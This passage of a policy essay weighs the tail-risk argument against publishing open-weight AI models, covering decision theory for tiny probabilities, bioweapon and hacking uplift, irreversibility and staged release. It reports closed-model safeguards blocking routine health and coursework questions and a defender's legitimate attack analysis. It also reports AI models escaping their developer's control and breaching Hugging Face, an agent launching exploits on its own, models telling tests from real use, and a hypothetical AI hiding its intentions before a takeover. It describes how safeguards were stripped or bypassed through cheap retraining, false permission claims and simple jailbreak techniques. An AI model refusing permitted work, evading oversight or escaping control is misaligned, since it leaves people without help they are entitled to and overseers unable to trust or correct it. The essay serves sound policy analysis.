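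A critic might still propose ignoring any risk below, say, one in 10,000, but small risks can add up to a large one. If developers publish 1,000 models and each adds a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people, together they add about a 1% chance, or roughly 100,000 expected deaths. The critic's rule would ignore the risk from every one of those models. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen divides risk by time instead. The chance that a pandemic destroys humanity between one and two o'clock on the afternoon of 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for the next hour, but it would be mad to ignore the danger of pandemics for that reason.

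Anyone who adds up the risks of 1,000 releases must also add up their benefits. The critic can likewise add up the risks of 1,000 microbiology textbooks, some of which surely helped someone dangerous. So the slicing argument defeats the proposal to ignore small risks, but it doesn't show that the releases do more harm than good.

### Do the probabilities have a basis?

The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI to use. The second is to reason from theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because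 they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. The third, and the only one left for AI, is the forecaster's own judgement.

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk at 3%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled forecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than that.

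Narayanan and Kapoor explain that track records can't show whose estimates of rare events to trust, because someone who wildly exaggerates tail risks can still have an excellent record. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times over. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with confidence would take roughly a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and a trillion with another.

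Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument, using a restriction on open models as their example. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban would mainly harm the businesses and researchers who stand to gain from open models. These people can reasonably reject a forecaster's estimate of the risk, and an official who has only the estimate cannot give them a reason to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

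This is a strong case against a ban justified by somebody's estimate of the chance of extinction. It is weaker against the tail-risk argument, which concludes that a developer should withhold its own model. Withholding a model doesn't limit other people's freedom as a ban does. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

There is also more evidence about misuse than about extinction by AI. Past pandemics show how many people a virus can kill, failed attacks such as Aum Shinrikyo's show where attackers get stuck, and researchers can test how much a model helps a novice. This evidence narrows the range of reasonable guesses about how much one release adds to the risk, though it doesn't give an exact figure.

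Poor evidence doesn't favour either side. A reader of the essay asked how its authors could be so sure that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, and likely to increase the danger, if nobody can estimate the danger. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, a forum post that surveys proposed cut-offs, considers a rule that would have us act on a well-measured 0.1% risk but ignore a speculative 5% risk. Such a rule would ignore risks that are hard to study, even though they can still kill people.

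The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven crew members, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it nearer one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the very crude standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

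Price's principle is convincing as a rule about which dangers deserve attention, but it doesn't follow that a government or a developer should act on all of them. Investigating a risk does little harm, so it makes sense to investigate even unlikely ones. Withholding a useful model does more harm, so it requires better evidence. Price notes that criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a grave error. A critic could make a similar argument about taking a useful model away from thousands of hospitals.

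The threshold for taking a risk seriously also cannot keep falling as the imagined harm grows. If it fell in strict proportion to the harm, and the harm had no limit, Pascal would have to take the mugger seriously.

### What decision theory offers for tiny probabilities

It would help to have a theory that explains why a one in 1,000 chance of disaster should count and the mugger's promise should not. Decision theorists have looked for one, but every option has an unpleasant consequence.

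*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows why with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on, and each trade seems as good as the last. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and soon dies.

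Taking every trade is reckless, but stopping means refusing a vastly better prize because of a very slight increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The only other option is to hold that every trade is an improvement and yet the last ticket is no better than the first.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating probabilities below some floor as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people live only once, so they have good reason to avoid gambles that will probably make their lives go badly. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that this argument is less persuasive in ethics, because how well the whole world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, and across enough of them even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed.

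It is also hard to say where the floor should be. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk sensible people ignored. Monton's own floor is about one in two quadrillion. He gets it from a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, for a prize that starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, but Monton would pay only $50 to play, in effect ignoring everything after the fiftieth toss. Buffon's floor would let someone ignore a release that adds a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but Monton's would not, because that chance is 20 billion times higher than his floor.

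The main problem with a floor is that it erases differences that plainly matter. Rethink Priorities describe someone who can fire either of two free missiles at an approaching asteroid. One has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting it, and the other has half that chance. If both chances are below the floor, the person has no reason to prefer the better missile. A more refined version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes when they are unlikely enough, but Kosonen points out that people who follow it can pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version leads either to the sort of verdict it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences.

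Rethink Priorities think a floor is easier to defend if it depends on the quality of the evidence. Evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is too coarse to distinguish a board 10.4 centimetres wide from one 10.6 centimetres wide. A person may then be entitled to treat the chance as zero. Rethink Priorities make an exception for cases like the asteroid, where underestimating the chance of success could be fatal and overestimating it only wastes a missile. An open-weight release resembles the asteroid case less closely, because withholding the model can also lead to deaths. The more the model would help people prevent or survive an attack, the weaker the resemblance.

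One response is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra happy day adds a little less than the one before and the total never passes some limit. If that limit is equal to a million of Pascal's happy days, and the chance that the mugger delivers is one in 10 quadrillion, then the mugger's best possible offer is worth a ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

The drawback appears when outcomes are already near the limit, and it is especially troubling when those outcomes are bad. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two options that depend on a fair coin toss. With the first, ten billion people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. With the second, the number who suffer on heads is a one followed by 80 zeros, and the one person gets two enjoyable days on tails. If ten billion people's suffering is already close to as bad as things can get, the second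 option comes out better, because the extra enjoyable day counts for more than all the extra suffering.

Limiting how bad any outcome can count does little to help critics of the tail-risk argument when the feared outcome is a pandemic. To weaken the argument much, the limit would have to be so low that killing 20 million people counted as hardly worse than killing 10 million. A higher limit would affect only arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives.

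**Accepting the result.** Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any modest benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better than the certain benefit. In his main example, $2,000 spent on malaria nets would certainly save one life. The same money could instead fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

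He admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting it leads to stranger results. If an option's value depends on the total value of everything that ever happens, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to rank a risky option and a safe one differently because they are unsure how well life went in ancient Egypt, even though neither option can affect it.

Accepting fanaticism would mean letting someone die of malaria, almost certainly for nothing. It also wouldn't settle the question of open models for the defender of the tail-risk argument. Publishing a model might, with some tiny probability, lead to the end of humanity, but it might also lead to a discovery that saves humanity from something else. A fanatic has to count both possibilities, and both also exist for a textbook. The decision would then depend on which probability is larger, and nobody has precise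 enough evidence to tell.

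## The reply that AI help differs in scale and generality

The parity argument assumes that a capable model is not relevantly different from universities, search engines and journals. Most defenders of the tail-risk argument disagree. They say a model helps people in ways no library can, and can help far more people than any teacher.

### What a model adds to a library

Someone who searches the internet has to find, judge and combine the useful parts of different pages, whereas a model combines them for the user. Jasper Götting, who studies pandemic risk at the non-profit SecureBio, calls this "a pretty stark qualitative difference" in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. A model also answers the user's specific question, which a textbook's author may not have anticipated. When an experiment fails, the user can describe what they did and get suggestions about which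 step went wrong.

Models also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Götting suspects that much of it seems impossible to write down only because people need years of experience to hold so many scattered fragments in mind. A model can draw on that many fragments at once, but a written answer can't train a beginner's hands to measure a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it.

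A model also works across fields, so someone who needs help with both chemistry and accounting can ask the same system. A model used as an agent, connected to software that lets it act, can carry out a task instead of explaining how to do it.

The table shows which of these things people could already get elsewhere.

| What the model does | Textbook | Search engine | Teacher | Hired expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
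| Combines scattered sources | Yes, on its own topic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the user's own question | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Finds the user's mistakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies practical know-how | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Works across every field | No | Yes | No | No |
| Carries out the task | No | No | No | Yes |

Every row contains a "yes", so none of these abilities is new in itself. But a library offers few of them and is therefore a poor comparison for the most capable models. A university is a better comparison for critics to use, because it has a teacher for nearly every subject.

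The table leaves out people's ability to refuse, which matters more for the probability of an attack. Someone who asks a virologist to help with a massacre will probably be refused and perhaps reported to the police. A closed model can do much the same, but retraining an open one to comply can be cheap. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's March 2024 *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* cites researchers who spent $200 on computing to retrain Meta's Llama 2 to answer virology questions even from a user who announced a plan to release a bioweapon.

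A sufficiently capable open-weight model would give an expert's help to anyone with the hardware to run it, whatever they intended to do with that help. Books are also available to people with harmful aims, but they can't troubleshoot an experiment. A human expert can, but has limited time and may refuse on moral grounds.

### Ability and motive

Amodei gives the fullest account of why this matters in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy wrote that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and protected information, but that the dangerous technologies of the new century would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Amodei thinks Joy went too far in proposing that humanity give up whole areas of technology,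 but agrees with him about the danger.

Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that the two rarely coincide. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. A person who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But neither used a disease that spreads from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, Seiichi Endo, tried to produce Ebola and failed.

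A capable model would break this protection by giving the loner the virologist's ability without changing his motive. Amodei mainly worries that a model will act like technical support, guiding an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever a step goes wrong. He is less worried that it will recite a dangerous fact, such as the genome of a virus.

Amodei's argument does not depend on his suspicion that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Even if they were unrelated, multiplying the number of able people would multiply the number who are both able and murderous. If he is right about the correlation, the danger grows faster still, because the people who gain the ability are more likely to be violent than the virologists who already had it.

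Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim that capable people are less likely to want to carry out attacks. He replies that only capable people succeed at difficult attacks, so successful attackers will look capable whatever the correlation between ability and motive in the wider population. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the record of successful attacks can't confirm the correlation he claims.

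He replies that the objection that "it's all on Google" was never true. Genomes are freely available, but certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. By the end of 2023, he writes, models provided more information than Google about some steps, and by mid-2025 Anthropic's own tests suggested that they might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas. Results from independent trials are less clear. This is a good answer to the availability claim, but it doesn't address the parity argument.

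### Would the wrong people bother?

Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that a model may be able to help a killer without any killer wanting that help. A biological attack might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent men have. It would also take months of work, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

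The number of attempts depends heavily on what fraction of people who want to kill many strangers would choose a disease and persist with it. Nobody has measured that fraction, but invented figures can show its effect. Suppose 100 million people could follow a good enough model through the whole process, and one in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 people, wants to kill as many strangers as possible. If one in ten of those would choose a disease and persist with it, there would be 100 attempts. If only one in 10,000 would, there would probably be none.

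Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Killers' preferences also change without any change in technology. In the United States, serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, apparently because murderers copy one another. So today's killers' limited interest in disease is weak evidence about the next generation. Amodei thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as many people could carry one out, but he considers the risk serious across millions of people over a few years.

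He adds that the motive "only has to materialize once". That is equally true of a textbook, so the difference between AI help and a textbook has to come from the number of people who could act on the motive.

### What thousands of biology doctorates show

Mass education has already spread biological skill widely. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, as Transformer points out, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the number in all of history at fewer than a couple of dozen. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, thinks there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it and are busy.

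The clean record among people with doctorates is good evidence that skill doesn't make people murderous, but weaker evidence about what murderous people would do with skill. A doctorate takes years of exams, supervision and daily contact with colleagues, and few violent or unstable people get through it. The record would look the same if almost nobody wanted to start a pandemic or if the people who did never finished the degree.

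The record also covers too few people to be very reassuring about a much larger group. Suppose universities had produced 10,000 skilled biologists a year for 25 years, and none of these 250,000 people had deliberately caused a pandemic. Together they would have lived about three million years since graduating. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic each year, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the true rate is probably lower. But it could easily be one in ten million. At that rate, the 250,000 graduates would cause an average of one pandemic every 40 years, while 100 million equally able people would cause ten a year.

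No model makes 100 million people equally able, and many people with doctorates couldn't make a pandemic virus either. The figures show only that giving AI help to millions of unselected people could be unsafe even if training thousands of selected people is safe.

Critics can reply that the difference is one of degree. A model explains things better than a search engine, just as a search engine finds things faster than a card catalogue. A difference of degree can justify different treatment, but only if something important changes along the scale, as when bath water becomes hot enough to scald.

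AI help might let an attacker skip the years of training. A search engine does not, because the user still has to learn how to do the work, usually among people who would notice something odd. Help good enough to replace the training would also remove the exams, the colleagues and the need for patience. Few people who defend universities would defend one that could turn any applicant into a competent virologist in a month, with no supervisor and no questions about their plans. A defender of the tail-risk argument can therefore apply the same rule to models and universities without closing any existing university.

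*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post by an anonymous biologist, denies that anything so abrupt is coming. The biologist argues that experiments, not intelligence, set the pace of biology. The perfect drug for a disease may exist among the 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, but reasoning alone won't find it. Capabilities therefore grow gradually, and society has time to respond.

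This argument is persuasive against the fear that a model will invent a new plague by reasoning alone. It is weaker when an attacker only wants to repeat what a laboratory has already done, because the discovery has already been made. Gradual improvement can also have sudden effects. If an attack requires ten skills, a person with nine of them still fails, so a small improvement that supplies the tenth may make the attack possible.

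### Generality helps both sides

Defenders stress the generality of models because an attack takes planning, purchasing and logistics as well as biology. A general model could help with all of this work, while a specialised tool helps with one part. Götting notes that most safety evaluations look at designing and producing a pathogen, and that the operational side is less well understood.

But generality also increases benefits, probably in more fields than it increases risks. A model that improves at everything becomes more useful to farmers, lawyers, nurses and programmers, while only a few subjects offer a route to mass death. In this respect, a general model resembles an education more than a weapons manual. The anonymous biologist wants supporters of strong regulation to show that AI's balance of harm and benefit is "uniquely imbalanced". That demand has the same weaknesses as the relative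 test, but defenders who count the risks of generality do have to count its benefits in every field.

Generality also makes it hard to block dangerous uses without blocking harmless ones. According to the same biologist, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 at launch blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Manheim would instead leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of a model's training. He accepts that this would make the model less useful for some research but suspects that the trade is worth it. With public weights, others could later train the missing subject back in, but the proposal at least shows that a developer can leave out one subject without giving up a general model.

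More importantly, a helper that knows every subject could improve a lone attacker's chances proportionally more than a research hospital's. The hospital already employs specialists for each stage of a project. The attacker can't recruit a team without risking exposure, so a general model would partly replace the organisation he lacks. Suppose a project has five stages, and a good team has an 80% chance of completing each one. The team finishes about 33% of its projects, or 59% if a model raises each chance to 90%. A lone amateur with a 20% chance at each stage succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If the model raises each chance to 50%, he succeeds once in 32, roughly a hundred times as often.

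AI help raises the amateur's chance of success by a much larger factor, but it adds more completed projects for the team, 26 per 100 attempts compared with three for the amateur. Most people who work without a team are harmless, including village doctors, self-taught students and founders of tiny companies. They would also benefit greatly from AI that can do the work of the colleagues they lack.

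### Hacking, where models already act

In computer crime, models now carry out parts of attacks as well as giving advice. *AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public database, lists five AI-assisted attacks in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Because the database counts published reports, some of the rise may reflect growing interest in the subject, but interest alone is unlikely to explain the growing share of attacks that AI partly carried out.

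An attack that began in January 2026 shows what a motivated person with little skill can gain from AI. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within six weeks. AI let them work at the scale of a large team, but they relied on basic lapses such as weak passwords, and they usually failed and moved on when a target was well defended.

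Other investigators disagree about how much skill still matters. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, got the opposite impression from prompt logs that hackers had left exposed. In those logs, skill largely determined what people achieved with AI, and novices ended up with crude tools they couldn't improve.

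The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each use of AI was, including its potential harm, and say their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Biasini looked at what the hackers built. Together, the findings suggest that AI lets unskilled people attempt more than before, but skilled people still get better results.

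A well-defended network's protection may not last. In December 2026, two OpenAI models working on their own broke into a hardened simulated company network where testers had planted no route in, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The month before, Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reported that Google's investigators had found an AI system exploiting software flaws without human input. Those flaws already had fixes, so organisations that had installed them were safe. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls AI's main contribution to hacking so far efficiency rather than innovation, but efficiency determines how many victims one criminal can reach.

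None of this yet shows what open weights add. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covers the same prompt logs, reports that the hackers used mostly closed models and usually got past their safeguards by simply claiming to have permission. Biasini found that in one case where a model refused, the hacker finished the job with an uncensored one. That switch would become more useful as open models approach the abilities of closed ones, a trend that Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already noted in July.

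Agents also help the victims of attacks. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the intruder was two OpenAI models that had escaped OpenAI's control. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that security teams need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His company depends on open models, but its staff did need one to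 analyse this attack.

Hacking is an imperfect guide to biological weapons. An AI agent can complete a cyberattack entirely on computers, but making a biological virus requires a laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2024 that this barrier was falling, since machines were doing more laboratory work and researchers could rent some of them remotely. Two years later, Transformer still judged many bioengineering tasks too complex to automate fully. Amodei also worries less about hacking than about biological weapons because hacking is much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

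The motives also differ, since many hackers want money, and far more people want money than want to kill millions. Even these hackers were slow to adopt AI, partly because, as Axios reported, they had little incentive to change tactics.

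## The reply that release cannot be undone

A developer that catches a hacker using its closed model can close the account. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't cut off a hacker who has them, or take them back if publishing them turns out to be a mistake. Many defenders of the tail-risk argument think this distinguishes a dangerous release from a new textbook.

### What a developer gives up

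In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

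Developers can withdraw a closed model within hours. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced the shutdown that day, and both models stayed offline for 18 days.

The developer of a closed model can also repair it for every user at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that the developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. A hospital probably will adopt it, but someone who downloaded the model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old copy.

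A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over monitoring and refusals. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. An open model's developer can supply filters that block dangerous requests, but anyone running the model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model itself are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of modified open models with the safeguards disabled.

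Websites that host open models can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined attacker can still find a saved copy.

Closed release isn't fully reversible either. If a closed model has explained a dangerous technique to someone, that person will still know it after the model is switched off. A thief could also copy the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. But the developer can at least stop its own service from causing further harm.

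### Nobody can recall a book either

If irreversibility were enough to rule out a release, it would rule out publishing any book or scientific paper. A publisher can stop printing a textbook but can't collect the copies already sold. A journal that retracts a paper marks it as unreliable and usually leaves it online.

The permanence of release does distinguish open models from search engines, whose operators can drop a page from the index, log searches and block a user. This helps defenders of the tail-risk argument, because search engines were a better example for the critics than textbooks. But the critics can use scientific publication instead, which also adds something new to the world and is just as permanent.

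| | Content fixed at release? | Answers the user's own question? | Can the supplier recall it? | Can the supplier monitor use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scientific paper | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search engine | No, the operator updates it | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model | No, the developer updates it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open model | No, anyone can retrain it | Yes | No | No |

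An open model, like a published paper, cannot be withdrawn once it is released, and it is as adaptable as a closed model. A defender of the tail-risk argument therefore has to explain why permanence is worse in something adaptable. There are three possible reasons: the model may have abilities nobody knew about at release, people may modify it later, and other tools may improve.

An editor and a microbiologist can read a manuscript before it is printed and judge what it teaches. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way, so developers have to test what the model does. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him and reports that in the same month, after extensive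 testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

Even a perfect test would describe a model only as it was when tested. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that both have the same base model and that Z.ai attributed the improvement to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this training included practice at finding security flaws. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws.

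GLM-5.2 was an open model, so another organisation with enough skill, data and computing power could have tried something similar. Few have Z.ai's resources, but the case shows how far a model's abilities can grow from the same starting point. Developers can partly anticipate this by attacking their own models before release, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss for harmful tasks. OpenAI reported that the retrained model stayed below its threshold for high capability, but the test covered only the training methods that OpenAI knew about and had the resources to try.

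The improvement of other tools is the weakest of the three. An open model becomes more useful to an attacker as agent software improves and more laboratories automate their work. But a virus's published genome also becomes more dangerous as DNA synthesis gets cheaper, and so does an old paper when a new model can explain it. On this point, open models differ from published research at most in degree.

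Hidden abilities are a better argument, because a developer that publishes weights makes a permanent decision about something it doesn't fully understand, whereas authors and editors usually understand a textbook very well.

### What waiting is worth

Keeping a choice open has what economists call option value when useful information may arrive before the choice has to be made. A developer that withholds a model this year can still publish it next year, but it can't undo a release. So the developer should compare publishing now with publishing later, as well as with never publishing.

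Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model would save 600 lives in each of the next two years. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed. If it does, publication adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. A year of testing would show whether the model has the ability.

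| Choice | Net lives saved if harmless (95%) | Net lives saved if dangerous (5%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1,200 | −18,800 | 200 |
| Test for a year, then publish if harmless | 600 | 0 | 570 |
| Publish now, recall after a year if dangerous | 1,200 | −9,400 | 670 |

Publishing now saves 200 lives on balance, so the six-step tail-risk argument would allow it, but waiting saves 370 more. The option in the last row is impossible for open weights, and its figure assumes that a year of use would reveal as much as a year of testing. In this example, waiting is better only because the developer can't recall the model. If it could, it would do best to publish at once.

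Delay would lose the 600 lives that a harmless model would have saved in the first year. If the model would save 1,000 lives a year instead, publishing now would be slightly better than waiting, saving an expected 1,000 lives rather than 950.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the testers learn. If they detect a dangerous model only half the time, and never raise a false alarm, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 370 lives to 135. If they detect it less than about one time in five, the developer should publish now. A year's wait in which nobody learns anything would cut the benefit of the release from 200 lives to 100. Krueger's warning about the limits of testing therefore supports both sides, because those limits make publication riskier and delay less useful.

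This explains why nobody needs to hold back an ordinary textbook for a year. Publishing a textbook is as irreversible as releasing model weights, but specialists can learn what the book contains within weeks. A longer wait would delay students' access and teach the publisher almost nothing.

A new scientific discovery is a harder case, because its discoverer may have no idea what others will do with it. Publishing it can't be undone either, yet journals delay publication over possible misuse only in exceptional cases. One difference is that a developer can let thousands of outsiders use a model, and watch what they do with it, without handing over the weights, whereas a scientist can't let people use an idea without telling them what it is. Developers can therefore learn a good deal before they release the weights, and users get some of the benefits in the meantime.

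Casper and colleagues recommend staged release of this kind. Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Anthropic, a competitor, found that simple techniques still got past the published model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

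Two weeks is very little time for repairs. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data among the most important techniques for open models. An audit can take place during a delay, but a developer has to select the data before training and may have to train the model again if it discovers the problem afterwards.

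Waiting can also give other people time to prepare. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities, arrived about five months later. That gave defenders a head start, though they still had to fix the vulnerabilities they had found.

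But a year is a long time for a model. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for a year, Hugging Face could not have used it to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Delay can also set back safety. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models speed up AI safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. It focuses on the risk that AI might take control from humanity, and argues that progress on that risk could matter more than deaths from misuse. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models helped Chinese developers of cheaper open alternatives.

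Option value also does not justify waiting forever. There will always be more to learn about a model, but each further year of testing will probably reveal less while forgoing as much benefit. A defender who would refuse to publish the model no matter what the tests found needs a different argument.

### Waiting for a small disaster first

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the people most worried about AI should mostly leave open models alone for now. He reasons that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but is eager to act, even to overreact, after one such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Covid. Campaigning for prevention therefore uses up a lot of political goodwill, and he would save it for threats where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

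In his view, a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a threat because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't put criminal hacking in this category, because if open models cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will panic and ban them long before the internet collapses. He expects the same of bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects the government to step in when, for example, an anthrax attack kills two people instead of one.

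Alexander doesn't claim that open models are safe, and he doubts they will last. But he thinks they could help keep ordinary people independent of a few large companies, and that their supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

This is advice to campaigners. A developer could accept all of it and still withhold a dangerous model, because withholding one's own model uses up no political goodwill. But if Alexander is right that a small disaster would bring an effective response, releasing a model is less dangerous than the permanence of release suggests. This conclusion depends on three assumptions.

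**Small harms come before large ones.** Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempts an attack every two years on average and that AI doubles the deadliness of attacks every four months. Going from twice as deadly to about a thousand times as deadly takes nine more doublings, or three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is 22%. If deadliness doubles every two months, the chance is 47%.

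He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. This helps his case a lot, because the 22% would fall to 5% if attempts became twice as frequent. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough.

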